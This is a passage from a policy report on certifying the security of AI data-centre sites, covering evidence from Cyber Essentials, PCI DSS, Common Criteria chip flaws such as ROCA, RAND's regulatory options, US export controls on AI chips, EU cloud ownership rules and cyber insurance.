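Britain's Cyber Essentials is a much simpler certificate, launched in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. At the basic level, an organisation completes a questionnaire and a certification body checks the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests.

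Official evidence on the scheme is unusually extensive. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among the holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85 per cent said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident about their security. The evaluation interprets this as a sign of overconfidence, which makes confidence a poor measure of the scheme's effect.

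Certificate holders also completed the survey online, while 491 of the 516 others answered by telephone, and people may describe their security more favourably to an interviewer. The evaluation did not measure whether certificate holders suffered fewer attacks, on the grounds that attacks are infrequent, victims may not disclose them, and other security schemes could be responsible for any difference.

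Academic tests provide better evidence about the controls. A 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which DSIT cites, found that the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were mitigated without them. This shows that the controls work against common attacks if an organisation applies them properly, but the study did not measure how many organisations apply them because of the certificate. Holders in the 2023 survey thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, although some said in interviews that certification had revealed gaps they did not know about.

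Insurance data comes closest to measuring incidents. Organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister gave a newer figure of 92 per cent in 2024 and said "we can now prove" that the scheme works.

That is too strong, because the insurer did not choose at random who got a certificate. Still, the gap exceeds the 75 per cent limit in the earlier example. Even if every certified organisation were careful and every other one careless, selection alone could produce an 80 per cent gap only if careless organisations made five times as many claims as careful ones, and a 92 per cent gap only if they made 12.5 times as many. Such differences are possible, especially if the groups also differ in size or industry, but a real benefit from certification seems likely.

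The scheme may help decide the question, because 35 per cent of the certificate holders surveyed said their main reason for first joining was that a government contract required it. Since these organisations did not join mainly out of concern for security, comparing their claims with those of similar firms that had no such contract would remove much of the selection effect.

In the survey, 42 per cent of the 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but customers of an AI site should still check for simple safeguards, such as prompt updates, even if the operator has a more prestigious management certificate.

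Take-up is the scheme's main weakness. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible. The share was much higher among large private businesses, at about 31 per cent. A voluntary certificate can help the organisations that obtain it but have little effect on a country's overall security if few do.

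### Payment cards

Payment card companies created PCI DSS after widespread fraud, because one careless shop could expose cards from many banks. The standard has 12 main requirements, which banks and card companies can enforce through contracts. A shop may use a different safeguard if it shows that the safeguard achieves the same purpose.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao found that PCI DSS scanners can miss known flaws. They built an online shop into which they could insert 35 faults, then hired scanning services to inspect it. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the industry's guidelines. The team also used its own tool to examine 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have prevented certification. The artificial shop is the more convincing part of the study, because the researchers knew which faults the scanners ought to find.

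An organisation can be breached soon after it is certified, as the American retailer Target was in 2013. Target obtained its PCI DSS certificate that September, according to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, a 2014 report by US Senate staff. Attackers entered its network in November and stole data on about 40 million cards. They had stolen login details from a contractor that serviced heating and cooling equipment. A cooling contractor could endanger an AI site in a similar way.

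Card companies have sometimes defended the standard by arguing that no company was fully compliant when attackers broke in. The claim may be true, but it means no breach can count as evidence against the standard. Investigators nearly always find some lapse after a breach, and they rarely examine companies that escaped one as carefully. A fair test would measure how often equally careful inspections find lapses at certified companies that nobody has attacked.

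### The 2017 flaw in certified security chips

A product certificate can fail even if the assessor examines the right component. The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, laptops and other devices. Many of these chips create RSA keys, which are commonly used for encryption and digital signatures. Each RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and an attacker who works out the primes can calculate the private key.

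Finding large random primes takes a small chip a long time. Infineon's software library used a shortcut and gave every prime this form:

> prime = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed product of small primes, and the chip chooses only *k* and *a* at random. This leaves far fewer possible primes than a free choice would.

In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues published an attack, now known as ROCA, that exploits the pattern using only the public key. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, or roughly five weeks on 1,000 cores. No known method could break a properly made key of that length on ordinary computers in any practical time.

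Products with the faulty library held certificates under FIPS 140-2 (the predecessor of FIPS 140-3) and under Common Criteria at EAL5+, a high level of scrutiny. Infineon said that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the prime-generating function as part of the library, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. Evaluators of such chips put a great deal of effort into physical tampering and side channels, but this weakness was mathematical.

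Nemec, Sys and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The library had been in use since at least 2012, and some of the affected chips were Trusted Platform Modules, which can serve as a computer's root of trust. Outsiders found the flaw by studying the keys the chips produced, without Infineon's source code. Once the pattern is known, a laptop can recognise an affected key in microseconds.

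In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab described another flaw in an Infineon library, which lets an attacker with physical access to a device recover a secret key from its electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level, even though such side channels are a central part of those evaluations. Repeated evaluations were therefore no substitute for a different team with a new approach. Many of the 80 may also have relied on earlier work on the same library.

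*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2024) matched Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates in bulk with a public vulnerability database. Some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which suggests that parts of certification do some good. But the database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, so an obscure product can look safer than a popular one that many researchers have attacked.

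*Chain of Trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced references between 5,394 Common Criteria certificates and found about a dozen components on which at least 10 per cent of certified products depended. A flaw in one such component can undermine many certificates at once, as ROCA did.

### Which findings apply to AI sites

Incident statistics will be little help in judging AI certificates. Suppose uncertified sites have a 5 per cent yearly chance of a serious theft and certification halves it. To have a good chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 900 site-years of data from each group, where a site-year is one site observed for one year. With 20 certified and 20 uncertified sites, this would take 45 years. The statistics might also miss some thefts, because a capable state might steal a model without anybody noticing.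 The kind of insurance data used to judge certification across thousands of small British firms cannot solve these problems.

The small number of sites does make inspection easier. A regulator with 60 investigators could not visit a million health organisations, but it could send a team to every large AI site each year. Fees should not be a serious obstacle, since FedRAMP's highest reported cost, $3.7 million, is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on accelerators.

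Delay would cost far more. If a site contains $10 billion of equipment that stays useful for five years, each idle month wastes about $167 million. Operators will therefore want to start work before the assessor finishes. GCC High was allowed to do this without a firm deadline, and customers came to depend on it so much that refusing certification became too disruptive. The same could happen if a government already relied on one of the few leading laboratories. A safer rule would let a site run less valuable models during the assessment and protected ones only after it passes.

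DSIT states that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks, so its good results don't show that a certificate will stop an intelligence service. An AI site still needs the scheme's five controls, because a capable state will use an easy route if it finds one. The evidence about self-declarations probably applies more strongly to AI companies, which have more to lose than most defence contractors if they are refused a certificate, and more to hide from competitors.

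Nuclear plants and contractors with classified information are closer comparisons, because they also face foreign states and a breach could cause great harm, but secrecy limits the public evidence about them. AI certifiers could copy the mock attacks that US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to use to test each nuclear power plant's guards at least once every three years. The plants receive notice, so the exercises do not fully reproduce a surprise attack, but they test the plants' defences without waiting for a real one. Repeated mock attacks on AI sites, using the same methods before and after certification, could show within a few years whether certified sites become harder to break into.

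## Attaching the certificate to purchasing, export licences or law

An operator that fails a security audit loses little unless somebody then refuses to buy from it, supply it with chips or let it train models. Governments can impose these consequences through purchasing, export licences or legislation, and insurers can apply weaker pressure by charging higher premiums.

The main argument for compulsion is that a firm does not bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose a laboratory faces a 2 per cent chance each year that a foreign state steals its best model. The theft would cost the laboratory $1 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $9 billion. Safeguards that halve the chance cost $30 million a year. The expected yearly benefits are:

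> to the laboratory: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million
>
> to everyone, including the laboratory: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

A laboratory that considered only its own losses would not pay for the safeguards, although they are worth more than three times their cost. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a laboratory will underspend whenever enough of the harm falls on others. Mitch and colleagues add that competing firms may neglect security because they expect their rivals to do the same. A common rule would reduce that pressure, at least among companies in the same country.

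### RAND's four options

In their study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues outline three possible compliance regimes for AI developers and a fourth option that relies on cooperation.

| Option | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What follows failure | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department | Government inspectors and attack testers | Repair deadline, fines, suspension of training, publicity | High | High | Heavy |
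| Authorisation for federal use | White House budget office and FedRAMP | Accredited outside assessors | Repair plan, then loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium that developers join voluntarily | Outside auditors and a consortium committee | Repair plan, loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | Each company, with government advice | No formal checks | No formal penalty | Low | Low | Light |

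The last three columns are RAND's judgements, not measurements. No country has tried the four options on AI companies and compared the results. A more detailed table in the same study rates the burden of industry certification as moderate instead of light, so a one-step difference in ratings is not enough reason to choose one option over another.

Under the binding option, developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations would face the strictest duties, including protection against foreign states. They would have perhaps 30 days to repair a critical failure. Fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2 per cent of yearly revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. The regulator could also halt training, and a developer competing closely with rivals would probably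 fear that more than a fine.

Authorisation for federal use has less policy support than when RAND proposed it in 2025. The plan would extend a 2022 White House memorandum on secure software, but the White House withdrew that memorandum's general requirement in January 2026. FedRAMP also no longer sees its role as deciding whether a service is secure enough. A new memorandum could revive the plan without an act of Congress. However, Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies can already use leading models through approved cloud services, while the developer does not have to apply the same controls where it builds the models. To close this gap, a purchasing rule should name the training site as well as the service.

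RAND doubts that an industry consortium running a certification scheme could punish anyone without government powers, and cites the electricity grid and payment cards as examples. Payment cards are a questionable example, because banks and card companies enforce the industry's standard largely through contracts. Cloud companies could enforce certification in a similar way, by refusing to host valuable models for laboratories without a certificate. However, some of them have invested in those laboratories or compete with them, so they would not be neutral enforcers.

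Voluntary collaboration could include shared intelligence, government attack tests and help with vetting staff. These would be valuable to laboratories that already want better security, but those that most need the help can decline it.

All four options focus on the developer. A law based on them could leave out the landlord and the cloud company, which may control the doors, the cooling and the management network. To certify whole sites, the law would have to place duties on those companies too.

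### Objections to a binding rule

Strict rules can keep small companies out of a market. RAND would therefore scale the duties, so that developers whose training runs use fewer than 10^23 operations only register their models, meet basic requirements and certify themselves. This largely removes the problem for start-ups, since a company that can afford a training run above the top threshold can also afford an audit. But the thresholds measure the size of the training run rather than what the model can do, so as training methods improve, a model worth stealing may fall below them. RAND would let the regulator's board set the thresholds, which would make updating them easier than changing a law.

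Making certification compulsory could also slow construction at a time when governments want more data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump supports rapid expansion despite local concerns. The delay would be modest for safeguards against criminal groups, since many of those safeguards already exist. It could be severe for SL5, which depends on hardware that chip makers have yet to build. A government could offset some of the delay by offering faster permits or grid connections to sites designed to the standard.

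Rules written into law can become outdated, as the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants did. Mitch and colleagues suggest combining exact requirements with goals, such as preventing capable states from reaching or copying model weights. A goal stays current for longer, but an assessor cannot easily test this one, because a site that knows of no theft may have failed to detect one. It would be better for the law to set who must comply, who checks and what the penalties are, and for a technical body to revise the controls every year. RAND also warns that government regulators may lack expertise and that companies may treat compliance as a checklist. Attack tests would help with the second problem, because testers can still break into a site that has completed its checklist.

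### Export licences and validated end users

The United States can set conditions for data centres in other countries because it controls exports of the chips they need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the export licences. An operator that rejects the conditions does not receive the chips, so BIS has the most power before delivery. Afterwards, it must rely on penalties and on the operator's need for more chips.

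In 2024 BIS opened its validated end user programme to foreign data centres. An approved site can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants must describe their physical and digital security and their customers, and agree to site reviews by US officials. BIS also seeks assurances from the host government. The approval is a licensing decision rather than a certificate that the site meets a published standard, but it gives operators a strong commercial reason to accept inspection.

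The January 2025 chip rule, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, made the programme much more ambitious. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes two kinds of approval. Companies based in the United States or 18 listed partners could obtain universal approval, which covered new sites in most of the world, while other companies could obtain national approval for a single country. A US company with universal approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the list.

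The rule also included an exception that let a company send the weights of a large closed model to a listed country, but only if it stored them in a facility that met the programme's baseline security obligations. This came close to making a security certificate a condition of holding a leading model abroad.

The security obligations were due to start in January 2026, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the approach was never tested. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing, but neither sets security conditions for data centres. It also deleted the export category for model weights, along with the storage condition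 attached to it.

The status of the validated end user programme is less clear. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the split into universal and national approvals among the 2025 rule's changes. The programme predates that rule, so removing the rule would not by itself abolish the 2024 version. An operator should confirm with BIS which version applies before designing a site around the programme.

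Some of the withdrawn conditions still appear in individual licences. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for exports to certain Middle Eastern countries. Case-by-case terms let BIS respond to a particular site but leave other operators without a common standard to build to.

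### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule mainly concerns who uses the chips. It restores earlier licence requirements for China and many other countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-based companies. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around shipment restrictions by using chips remotely in a third country.

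An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power used in US export rules. About 570 chips rated at 21,000 units each would reach it. Linked sites count together, and the requirement can apply to chips already installed if the operator takes on new customers. Morrison Foerster says sites already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027.

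A data centre with excellent guards and firmware could therefore still break the rule because of who its customers are. To check compliance, an assessor would need to know each customer's ultimate parent and computing use.

Independent audits could help here because signed assurances have limited value. Morgan Lewis warns that such assurances cannot outweigh other signs of a violation, and describes a 2025 settlement in which an exporter paid $140 million over violations it had reason to know about. Under BIS guidance from May 2025, it is a warning sign if a data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips it ordered. An auditor's site visit could provide far more reliable evidence of this than a sales contract.

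### Conditions on chip sales to China

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and began to judge applications case by case, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. The change covers chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the conditions, which include:

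- *Testing.* An independent laboratory based in the United States has to test the chips before each shipment. It cannot have financial ties to the exporter or the user.
- *Site security.* The exporter has to describe the customer's physical security measures.
- *Customer screening.* The recipient has to vet its own customers and keep banned users from reaching the chips remotely.
- *Volume.* Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity of that product shipped to US customers.

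The laboratory confirms that the chips match the application and do not exceed the performance limits. It does not have to look for hidden circuits or flawed firmware, so a Chinese buyer could not use the result as a security certificate. The site conditions likewise serve American policy. They are meant to keep the chips away from military and other banned users, not to protect the buyer's models.

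The testing rule is still a useful precedent. It makes each shipment depend on a test by a laboratory with no stake in the sale, and BIS receives the result before the chips leave. A government could use the same arrangement for firmware or attestation tests.

### The AI Action Plan and the White House Accord

Export licences do not apply to a data centre in Texas that buys its chips from an American company, yet many of the most valuable models are in the United States. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses domestic sites. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the plan, which calls for data centres for military and intelligence use to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to RAND's definition of SL5. But this provision concerns government work, and the plan does not require commercial laboratories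 to meet the standards that NIST began drafting as a result of the plan.

The newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX are committed to it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that the White House published in December:

| Due by | What each company has promised |
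|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) |

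None of these commitments mentions data centres, chips or suppliers. The Straits Times says the Accord includes protections against unintended system access, so an auditor might examine some network security. A company could still meet every deadline without letting the auditor into a server hall. Microsoft and Amazon, which run data centres for other AI companies, are not among the six.

The companies must hire auditors by the end of the month, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own minimum standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as inviting the companies to police themselves. In RAND's scheme, this is voluntary collaboration with an auditor added. A company that wants a broader audit could have the auditor's contract cover the site, the management network and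 the suppliers now.

### Europe's dispute over foreign ownership

The EU has spent years arguing about whether a cloud security certificate should depend on who owns the provider. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a first draft of a common cloud certification scheme (EUCS) in December 2020. Later drafts would have reserved the highest level for providers based in the EU and free from foreign control. France supported such rules, while the Netherlands and several other countries opposed them. A draft in March 2024 dropped the ownership rules, and European companies including Airbus and Orange objected. The EU had not adopted the scheme when the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026.

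Supporters of an ownership rule point out that even a well-protected American provider has to obey American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that a provider controls even if the data is in Europe, and locks and firewalls don't prevent the provider from complying. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds can help protect stored data, but the US government might also order the provider to suspend its service.

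Opponents reply that ownership does not measure how well a provider resists attack. A ban could push customers from a large foreign provider with a strong security team to a less secure European one. It would also protect European firms from competition, which makes the security motive harder to trust.

France has its own stricter qualification, SecNumCloud. It limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent in total. S3NS, a company controlled by the French group Thales, obtained the qualification in December 2025 for a service built on Google's cloud technology. The arrangement reduces Google's legal control over the service, but S3NS still depends on Google for the underlying software.

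European ownership only partly frees an AI site from American control. The accelerators would probably still be American designs, with firmware that the American vendor signs. The November export rule also continues to apply to covered chips after delivery, whoever owns the building. A European owner could therefore refuse some American demands for data but still need an American licence to serve certain customers.

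Reporting security and foreign control separately is better. A customer could then see that one provider resists attackers at SL3 but answers to a foreign government, and that another has a European owner but resists only SL2. A hospital and a defence ministry might reasonably choose differently. The EU could still exclude foreign-controlled providers from sensitive contracts through its purchasing rules. The planned Cloud and AI Development Act is a natural place to settle that question. The Commission announced the Act in April 2025, along with a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

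### Mutual recognition

If every country wrote its own scheme, a company with sites and customers in several of them might need a separate audit for each. The audit fees would be minor compared with the cost of meeting conflicting requirements, especially for chips and buildings. Each extra team of inspectors would also learn where the site was weak.

About 30 countries accept Common Criteria product certificates issued by other member countries, an arrangement called mutual recognition. Since 2014 their agreement has generally covered only certificates up to EAL2 or those that follow a protection profile the members developed together. Countries are more willing to rely on a foreign laboratory for modest assurance than for products that protect their most sensitive secrets.

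AI sites would probably follow the same pattern. Britain might accept an American audit of door controls, firmware updates and defences against criminals, but it would be less likely to accept an American finding that a site could withstand every intelligence service, including America's own. Governments could still agree on common test methods and report formats, so that a second country had to repeat only the parts it did not trust. They would also have to tell one another when they suspended a certificate, or an operator could keep using it abroad.

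### Insurance

Insurers could use the certificate to set premiums without any new law. Britain's Cyber Essentials already includes a small insurance policy for eligible organisations with a turnover under £20 million, and the lower claims among certificate holders give insurers a reason to offer discounts. At an AI site, insurers can best price the risk of fires, power failures and cooling faults, because they have years of claims from ordinary data centres. They have very little experience of stolen models. One firmware flaw could also affect many insured sites at once, which makes a large loss harder to spread.

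State attacks are particularly hard to insure. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. A laboratory's policy could therefore cover an attack by a criminal group but not one by a state, the attacker the laboratory fears most.

Even a perfectly priced policy would not correct the underspending in the example at the start of this section. The insurer would cover the laboratory's $1 billion loss, so the safeguards would reduce its expected claims by $10 million a year, which is too little to fund a discount that would pay for $30 million of safeguards. If the law also made the laboratory liable for the other $9 billion, the saving would rise to $100 million and the insurer would have good reason to insist on the safeguards. But a court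 would have to connect later harm to a particular theft, and the laboratory might go bankrupt before paying. Such liability would work only if the law also required the laboratory to hold enough insurance or capital to cover it.
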